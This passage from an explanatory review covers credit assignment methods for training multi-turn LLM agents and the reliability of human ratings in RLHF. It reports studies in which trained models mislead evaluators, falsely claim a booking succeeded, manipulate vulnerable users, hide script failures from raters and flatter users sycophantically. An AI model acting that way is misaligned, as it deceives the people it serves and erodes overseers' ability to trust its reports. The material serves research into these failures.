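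The method needs no second model and no extra attempts, so it adds almost no computation beyond the bookkeeping. But it works only if states recur and the software can recognise them. If every state in a group is different, there are no actions to compare, and only the GRPO advantage remains. When only two or three attempts pass through a state, the comparison also credits actions for later luck.

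Simulated homes and shops fit these assumptions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues raised the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks to about 90%, from 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the gain was up to 9 points.

### A critic that sees hidden information

SWEET-RL (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model, the critic, to score each turn as an agent works with a simulated user to write a program or design a web page. During training, the critic is given the reference solution, but the agent is not. The critic learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, using a Bradley-Terry loss that raises the turn scores of the more successful attempt relative to those of the other. The agent then generates several outputs for a turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to prefer the higher-ranked ones. With an 8-billion-parameter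 Llama model, SWEET-RL's success rate was about 6 percentage points higher than that of earlier multi-turn methods.

This approach requires a reference solution for every training task and enough compute to train and run a critic. It also assumes that an action rated highly by a critic with access to the solution is a good choice for an agent without it. A critic given the finished program might score a lucky guess about what the user wants above a sensible question, even though asking would work better across many users.

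Zhang and colleagues, whose token rewards appeared in the previous section, use hidden information without a second model. After an attempt ends, they give the policy a text describing useful procedures for the task and measure the probability it then assigns to each token of the attempt. Tokens that score above the average for their turn receive more credit. A gate weakens this signal when the model's confidence is not associated with high reward within a group. The method requires an extra scoring pass and suitable instructions for every kind of task.

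A critic can also work with no hidden information and with much less computation than in ordinary PPO. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one critic to forecast rewards before each turn and before each token. The turn forecasts set the average credit for an output, and the token forecasts only redistribute that credit within the output. For a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, keeping just 2 of the critic's 28 layers cut the critic's computing time by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and the agent's success rate rose. A 7-billion-parameter agent reached success rates of 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop.

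### A language model that judges the steps

A developer can instead ask a language model to rate each turn. Zhang's survey describes TARL, which does this for agents that use tools. TARL raised the pass rate on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by over 6% relative to other reinforcement learning methods. The survey also describes a hybrid that uses a program to check turns where possible, such as those that run a database query, and leaves planning and communication to a judge.

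He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-R2*, used a judge to train agents that answer questions by searching. The judge labels each retrieved passage as useful or not. If $u$ of $M$ passages are useful, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{outcome}}\left(1 + \frac{u}{M}\right),$$

where $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with six useful passages out of ten earns 1.6, while a wrong answer earns 0 however good the search was. The designers chose this form so that an agent could not earn reward by retrieving good passages without solving the task. It also avoids the collapse described in the previous section, because attempts in a group of failures all earn 0 and get no advantage from small bonuses.

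The reward can still favour a less accurate policy. An agent that answers 60% of questions correctly with half of its passages useful earns 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 on average, while one that answers only 50% correctly but retrieves only useful passages earns 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The reward also covers the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify which search was useful. To address this, Search-R2 prompts the same language model to act as a refiner, which decides whether to accept an attempt and, if not, finds the step where it went wrong. The agent then resumes from just before that step, and reinforcement learning trains both roles together. He and colleagues report consistent gains on seven question-answering benchmarks with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

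Using a model to judge steps adds a model call for every turn or passage and relies on the judge to recognise useful steps. A model that judges its own steps may overrate them. Zhang classes scores from judges and critics as proxies unless they have been checked against reruns from a restored state.

### Credit without a separately trained reward model

Two methods from 2026 avoid both step labels and a trained critic. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure whether each tool call makes the known correct answer easier to predict. The reference policy reads the transcript after every call and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability after call $k$, the remaining gap and the call's credit are

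$$d_k = 0.1 - \bar\ell_k, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}.$$

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of $\log 2 = 0.69$, whether the gap was large or small. Suppose the gap starts at 3.0. A search returns only a list of links and leaves the gap at 3.0. Opening the right page reduces it to 1.5, and then opening a misleading page raises it to 2.0. The credits for these three calls are 0, 0.69 and −0.29.

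The search also deserves some credit because it found the link. So TRACE gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credit of the next two calls, with weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. The search then gets a credit of 0.15. Training multiplies this averaged credit by 0.2 and adds the result to the attempt's GRPO advantage. The last few turns also get an extra share of the outcome.

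Even if every attempt in the group failed, the search now has an advantage of 0.03 instead of 0. But in a group of four with one success, the same search in a failed attempt has −0.58 + 0.03 = −0.55, so training still discourages it, only slightly less. TRACE therefore adds most where GRPO alone gives no training signal. The one-step credits telescope like potential-based rewards, so redundant calls cannot raise their total, but with the averaging and the extra share of the outcome, this guarantee no longer holds exactly.

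TRACE requires one scoring pass over each transcript and a short answer known in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work as directly for a coding agent, whose correct output may be a patch across several files. The step credit also needs careful tuning. In single training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached 35.6% accuracy at its best settings, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. TRACE's accuracy fell to 31.1% when the step credit had too much weight and to 28.9% when the lookahead was too long.

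Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent nominate its own important turns. When the transcript grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the few earlier turns that it found decisive. Left alone, an agent could cite everything, so the software compares citations across all attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same action if the documents they returned largely overlap. The comparison then sets a multiplier for each cited turn's advantage:

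| Attempt's result | Who cited a matching turn | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least two successful attempts and no failed one | 2.5 |
| Success | This attempt only | 1.5 |
| Success | Both successful and failed attempts | 1 |
| Failure | At least two failed attempts and no successful one | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Failure | Any other case | 1 |

If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a turn in a successful attempt normally has an advantage of 1.73. Self-Credit raises this to 4.33 for a turn that several successful attempts cite. It cannot help on tasks that the agent never solves, because every advantage is then 0 and multiplying it changes nothing.

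The method needs no critic or judge, but it assumes that the software can match actions across attempts and that each turn contributes independently to the result. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is only approximate, since opening a document depends on the search that found it. The comparison across attempts matters as much as the citations. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 28.9%. When the researchers removed only the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 26.5%, and the agent searched excessively without committing to an answer.

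### Hand-written rewards for format, tool use and length

Most training recipes also include simple rules, which can have disproportionately large side effects. The outcome reward in TRACE includes 0.1 for a well-formed answer. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong and one is also badly formed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that one an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. This teaches the format quickly, but it also reinforces seven well-formed but wrong answers.

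Self-Credit is stricter and gives 0 to any attempt with an invalid citation line, so a correct answer can count as a failure. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. As the previous section described, a bonus per tool call can reward delay, and a length penalty can favour short wrong answers. Progressive reward shaping, one response in Zhang's survey, emphasises format early in training and task accuracy later.

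### Success rates against outcome-only training

The clearest comparisons keep the model and task the same and change how training assigns credit. The table shows the percentage accuracy of search agents on difficult questions. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, while GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch use the open web. The baseline, GRPO, uses only outcome rewards.

| Experiment | Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
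|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Qwen3 4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| TRACE | Qwen3 30B | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| TRACE | Qwen3 30B | GAIA | 45.6 | 44.7 | 52.0 |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3 8B | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3 32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit | Gemma 4 E4B | GAIA | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39.2 |
| Self-Credit | Gemma 4 E4B | xbench-DeepSearch | 11.3 | 12.0 | 16.7 |

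Both new methods beat the baseline in every row, while GiGPO clearly beats it in only one, despite its large gains on simulated household and shopping tasks. A likely reason is that search agents seldom return to exactly the same state, so GiGPO has few steps it can compare fairly. But these GiGPO results come from researchers testing their own competing methods, who may have tuned GiGPO less carefully.

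Part of Self-Credit's advantage comes from its summaries, which the GRPO agents did not have. A fairer baseline is SUPO, which trains an agent to summarise but gives every turn the same credit. SUPO reached 32.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 36.9% with the 32-billion one, and Self-Credit scored 8.5 and 10.1 points higher. The BrowseComp-Plus test in these experiments had only 83 questions, so 10 points is about eight questions. Yin and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise from training, but the small number of questions still leaves an uncertainty of about 5 points on each score. Training also took a lot of computing power. Each BrowseComp-Plus run used 64 Nvidia B200 processors and collected about 29,000 attempts, 256 in each of 115 steps.

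The table can't show whether TRACE or Self-Credit is better, because the experiments differed in more than the method. Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions, while Yin and colleagues trained on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus itself and used a language model to grade the answers. Even the GRPO baseline scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model in one experiment than with an 8-billion-parameter model in the other.

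Such problems are common. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment and found that 40 compared their method with one that assigns credit to whole trajectories. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and another 21 matched them in part. Half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Ten repeated the training, and seven repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much one trained agent's score varies but not whether training would work again. VETTA's averages on ALFWorld and WebShop also come from repeating only the evaluation. Only 21 papers directly reported how many extra resources their method used. The 42 papers are not a random sample of the field, but these problems are reason enough not to average their gains or rank the methods by them. Zhang dropped a table of reported gains from the survey for the same reason.

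### Do agents make better decisions at each step?

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean better intermediate decisions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this by comparing a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training. They put both versions in the same situations, drawn equally from each version's attempts, and sampled 16 actions from each. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they calculated exactly how good every action was. In DeepCoder-MT, a programming task with several turns, they ran unit tests on the code from each step.

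The trained agent completed more tasks, but its next action was better than the original model's in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. On average, its actions were no better, and slightly worse in places. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

The trained agent was better at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step in about two thirds of cases. After the same errors, it completed 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the original model, and 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. Recovery takes extra turns, so the trained agent's advantage shrank when the researchers lowered the turn limit, and on some tasks the original model did better. This reliance on recovery is a concern for agents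 that handle payments or databases, because they may not be able to undo a mistake.

These measures of step quality have limits. A programming step that prints a variable to locate a bug may be the right step even if no new tests pass. The FrozenLake scores assume perfect play afterwards, so they can undervalue a cautious move that suits an imperfect player. Still, the results are consistent across the two tasks even though the measures are quite different, so neither flaw is likely to explain the whole result.

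The experiment used outcome rewards, so it did not test whether step rewards do better. Self-Credit offers some evidence that they can. Its 32-billion-parameter agent opened a document containing the answer for 49.4% of questions, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. It also took three times as many turns as GRPO's agent, which gave it more chances, but ECHO, a rival method, took even more turns and did so for only 30.1%.

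Zhu and colleagues also tried step-level signals, and their results depended on the quality of the signal. In FrozenLake, both exact step rewards and GiGPO kept performance steadier when turns were scarce. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions where no exact step score exists, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO and gave no advantage under tight turn limits. The researchers therefore also tried a remedy they call BudgetMix RL, which needs no step rewards. It varies the number of turns allowed during training, so the agent cannot always count on having time to repair its mistakes. This improved success across different turn limits, and the quality of single steps declined less.

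## How reliable are human ratings as a training signal?

A program can score a move in a grid game or a function that has unit tests. But the reward for much of what an agent does, including how it explains its work to a user, still depends on people's judgement, which can fail in different ways. Random error occurs when a rater slips and would choose differently on another day. Real disagreement occurs when raters want different things. Shared error occurs when most raters make the same mistake, for example because a confident closing message contains no sign that the agent skipped a test.

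### What more ratings do to each kind of error

Suppose a developer asks several people to choose between two closing messages and uses the one the majority picks. In the middle column of the table, all the raters prefer the same message, but each independently picks the other by mistake 30% of the time. In the right-hand column, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing message A and otherwise chooses B.

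| Number of raters | Random error: majority picks the better message | 60–40 split: majority picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 65% |
| 15 | 95% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Collecting more votes reduces random error. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, more votes make A almost certain to win, whatever caused the split. If the split reflects taste, the majority result omits the preference of the 40% who wanted B. If the 60% chose A because they believed its false claim that every test passes, more votes make the wrong choice almost certain. The vote counts look the same in both cases, so the developer can tell them apart only by checking the claim or asking raters for their reasons.

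A reward model seldom has many ratings of the same pair, but it pools similar comparisons, which has much the same effect. If raters pick the worse message by mistake 30% of the time, the score gap will be about $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ in favour of the better message. Random errors like these shrink the gap but don't reverse it. But if 60% of raters believe a false claim, the message that makes the claim gets the higher score, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

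*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the loss is larger. Raters always value one kind of action at 1. They value a second kind at 10 when they notice its merit, but 60% of the time they miss the merit and value the action at 0. Raters comparing the two therefore prefer the first kind 60% of the time, even though their valuations average 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

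### How often raters agree

The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A separate group that OpenAI hired without its screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues compare these figures with 73% agreement among the researchers in the earlier summarisation project. Casper and colleagues give a range of 63% to 77% across three early projects, including agreement between labelers and researchers.

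An agreement rate says little about accuracy by itself. If two raters share the same view of what is better and each independently slips with probability $e$, they agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

If two raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 73% agreement means each chooses the worse response in 16% of pairs. But raters who were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest would also agree 73% of the time. Raters who were all fooled by a misleading message would agree 100% of the time.

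Asking the same person twice helps isolate random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68%. When they had originally found one response only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). By the formula above, 68% agreement corresponds to a slip rate of 20% in each session. The sample is small and the task differs from InstructGPT's, but random error of that size could explain most of the disagreement between InstructGPT's labelers.

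Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. Even experts agree more on some qualities than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on reframing and only 0.40 on endorsement.

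Specialist raters can do better on tasks that suit them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons, used specialists for science, code and multilingual tasks and reports a kappa above 0.8 in every part. This version of kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones, so the figure isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 73%.

Agreement can also rise because raters paste both outputs into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, in which case they share its mistakes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used them for open-ended questions. Both figures concern writing, not choosing between two outputs.

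Even inconsistent answers may not cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. They found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict can therefore depend on which annotators a developer keeps, though the reversals do not show which verdict was right.

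Standard checks may miss unreliable human ratings. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped the preferences that annotators had expressed, and the annotators failed to notice. When reward models learned from the resulting unstable labels, the usual evaluation metrics did not visibly change.

### What better data collection can fix

Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a different approach or additional safeguards, though they said the boundary is not sharp. Their tractable problems include careless mistakes, unrepresentative or malicious raters, and raters who see only part of what happened. Their fundamental problems include tasks too hard for people to judge, raters whom a model can mislead, the trade-off between the cost and quality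 of feedback, and the use of one reward function for people with different values.

Developers can hire specialist raters to reduce careless or uninformed ratings, but specialists cost money. Lambert writes that a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, and that developers discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. He also warns that raters share biases their instructions often don't cover, such as choosing a reply mostly for its opening. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much the leading developers' data has improved.

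### Can training make models better at misleading raters?

A policy trained on human ratings is rewarded when evaluators approve of its output, even if the output is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the consequences on two tasks with paid evaluators. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

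The researchers trained the models with PPO. For reading, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This imitated how the students checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

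The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed after training. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
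| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing, so a larger panel of evaluators might have made the verdicts even less accurate. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier, but the programs had become harder to read. One of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's clearer program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

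Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later raised a serious objection to the reading result in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts. They examined the code and found that the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. A policy trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write persuasive arguments.

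They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model with a longer context and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues' policy had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but again cut the story short for the policy and hid it from the reward model, accuracy remained close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from providing the story.

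The critics did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three set-ups. Another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable defence of using a weak reward model, but it does not explain why the policy should also have to answer without the story.

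The programming result is stronger evidence. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics think this probably doesn't explain most of the effect. The experiment had only ten evaluators, and its reward came from two easy tests instead of a learned model of human preference. The experiment shows that training against a weak check can produce errors that people who check in the same way will miss. The size of the effect in a well-built RLHF system is unknown.

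### When users supply the ratings

User feedback costs a developer almost nothing. Lambert notes that applications often ask users to choose between two replies or click a thumbs-up, and that some developers train on this feedback while others use it only for evaluation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on user feedback, using language models to simulate the users and rate the replies. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the conversations with especially high or low ratings.

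In one of the four settings, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another setting, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement. These learned behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters.

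A model can learn to manipulate users even if only a few of them give misleading feedback. When 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated everyone else normally. Suppose an honest reply satisfies 90% of ordinary users but only 30% of vulnerable ones, while a manipulative reply satisfies 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that is always honest satisfies 88.8% of users, and one that manipulates only the vulnerable satisfies 90.0%. The difference is small, so a developer who watches only the average could easily miss the manipulation.

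Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on standard safety benchmarks but made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about the booking but led it to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

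The study's main limitation is that it used simulated users, some of whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. Testing real users would have been costly and ethically difficult. Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues. He and his fellow critics argue that user feedback has already caused such problems in deployed systems. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had added a reward based on users' ratings. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output.

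Users of coding agents also give feedback by accepting or rejecting edits. They make these decisions during real work, but usually before they have had time to find a subtle bug. Suppose users accept 90% of correct edits, 80% of wrong edits that look right and 20% of edits that are obviously wrong. If an agent's edits are correct 70% of the time and obviously wrong the rest of the time, users accept 69% of them. If another agent's edits are correct only 60% of the time but always look right, users accept 86%, so training on acceptance would favour the second agent. Later reversals and bug reports could correct some of these ratings, if the developer can trace them to the edit that caused the problem.

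### What raters of agents cannot see

Users in the booking task gave bad ratings to honest reports because they could not see the failure. People who rate agents often can't see everything that happened. The software-engineering attempts described earlier averaged about 131,000 tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one attempt would take more than six hours to read, so a rater is likely to judge it by the closing message and perhaps a short log.

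Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of a trajectory $\tau$, and $o(\tau)$ the part of it that the rater sees. The rater has to guess what happened, and $B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))$ is the probability they give to each possible trajectory $\tau'$. If the rater chooses according to the expected value under that guess, the reward model learns

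$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

Training therefore maximises how good trajectories look to the rater. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of $G_{\text{obs}}$ more precise. The same applies to DPO because it fits the same comparisons.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The coding agent could do something similar. Suppose that after fixing the renewal function, it should run a script to correct the renewal dates already stored in the database. The script works half the time. Success earns 6 points. Failure loses 4 because it leaves some records damaged, and hiding the failure loses another 1 because nobody knows to repair them. Skipping the script earns 0.

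The rater sees a success message, an error message or an empty log. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the script or that it hid a failure. If a hidden failure scores −5 points, a skipped script scores 0, and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, then the expected score for an empty log is 0.2 × (−5) = −1 point.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
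|---|---|---|
| Runs the script and shows any error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Runs the script and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the script | 0 | −1.0 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better for the user. A more suspicious rater helps only if the suspicion is strong enough. The rater values a visible error at −4 points, so hiding it earns a higher rating whenever the rater thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is below 80%.

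Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and it makes the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, if a successful step leaves no trace and raters assume the agent skipped it, the agent may learn to fill the log with unwanted detail. Lang and colleagues proved that if any given trajectory always looks the same to the rater, and RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these two faults.

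A developer who knew exactly what raters could see and what they believed could correct for it during training. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that used the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail even with unlimited ratings, because two different rewards may lead to identical ratings. For instance, if a successful script produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, a developer cannot use the ratings to tell the values of the two outcomes apart. Casper and colleagues had classed partial observation as tractable, and it may be when raters can inspect the missing records.

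### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual defence of RLHF is that people can recognise good work they could not produce, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions for why preference data works. The simulated backflip is an ideal case because a clip of one or two seconds shows everything that matters. This defence applies poorly to a database script that fails silently, since the rater has to investigate to discover the failure.

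People can miss errors even when they have all the information. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. In another study they cite, people overlooked security flaws that coding assistants had introduced.

Even when judging an output is easier than producing it, human ratings can be too unreliable for training. A rater might judge 95% of a model's usual outputs correctly. But training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those the rater wrongly scores highly, so these mistakes can become common. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the students' error rate in judging outputs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after training, on the same set of problems. A developer therefore has to measure raters' accuracy again on the trained policy's outputs, using a more reliable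 check than another quick rating.

### Does AI help make raters more accurate?

AI assistance can give raters information they would not have had time to find. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

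Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters of those sentences also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence instead made them rely on it too much. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. For a coding agent, the equivalent of evidence without a verdict might be the failed command and its output. Jain and colleagues also report that CriticGPT, an AI critic, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

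Suggested answers can also change people's ratings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but they worked no faster. When the researchers tested language models against these annotations, the models' scores rose sharply on some labels because the annotators had moved towards the model's answers.

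*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, on tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe actions by agents. Without help, panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they often made mistakes on different questions. If someone could always tell which of the two to trust, accuracy would reach 78.0%.

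The researchers tested two ways of helping raters. In the first, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. In the second, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them. The table compares each method with unassisted panels.

| Help from AI | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
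| Task divided by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With the AI's help, raters did better on questions it had answered correctly but corrected far fewer of its mistakes, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The help had replaced some independent human errors with errors shared with the AI. The groups were not randomised, so other differences between them may have contributed. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence did not solve the problem either. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. On detailed unsafe plans for agents, unassisted panels were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw Sonnet's answers and 84.9% for those who worked with Gemini.

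## Why does training on approval produce sycophancy?

People tend to like answers that agree with them, so raters can reward a wrong answer even when the right one is easy to check. A policy that learns from their approval may become sycophantic. It may endorse a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat when someone stops exercising. It may also give up a correct answer as soon as the user questions it, or praise work and decisions that don't deserve it.

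Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the assistant should have corrected or questioned what the user said.

### The first measurements

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large tests in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each prompt, an imaginary user introduced themselves, stated a view on politics, philosophy or AI research, and asked a multiple-choice question. Larger models more often picked the answer that matched the user's view. The rate was similar after many steps of RLHF or none, so these results did not identify RLHF as the cause. In a later rerun of one of the tests on OpenAI's models, however, the models without fine-tuning matched the user's view only slightly more than half the time, while some of the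 fine-tuned ones were clearly sycophantic.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks.

| What the user did | How the assistants responded |
|---|---|
| Claimed to like, dislike or have written a text, then asked for feedback | More praise for texts the user liked or wrote, more criticism for those the user disliked |
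| Replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often apologised or switched to a wrong answer; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Accuracy fell by up to 27% (Llama 2); GPT-4 held up best |
| Named the wrong author of a famous poem | Often repeated the wrong name, although each assistant could identify the real poet when asked |

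### What people's comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used those differences to predict which response the rater had chosen. The statistical model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

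Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

The team tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose these fuller corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to other people's beliefs and could not look anything up, so persuasive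 writing probably misled them more than flattery did. The sycophantic answers were also unusually convincing, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples.

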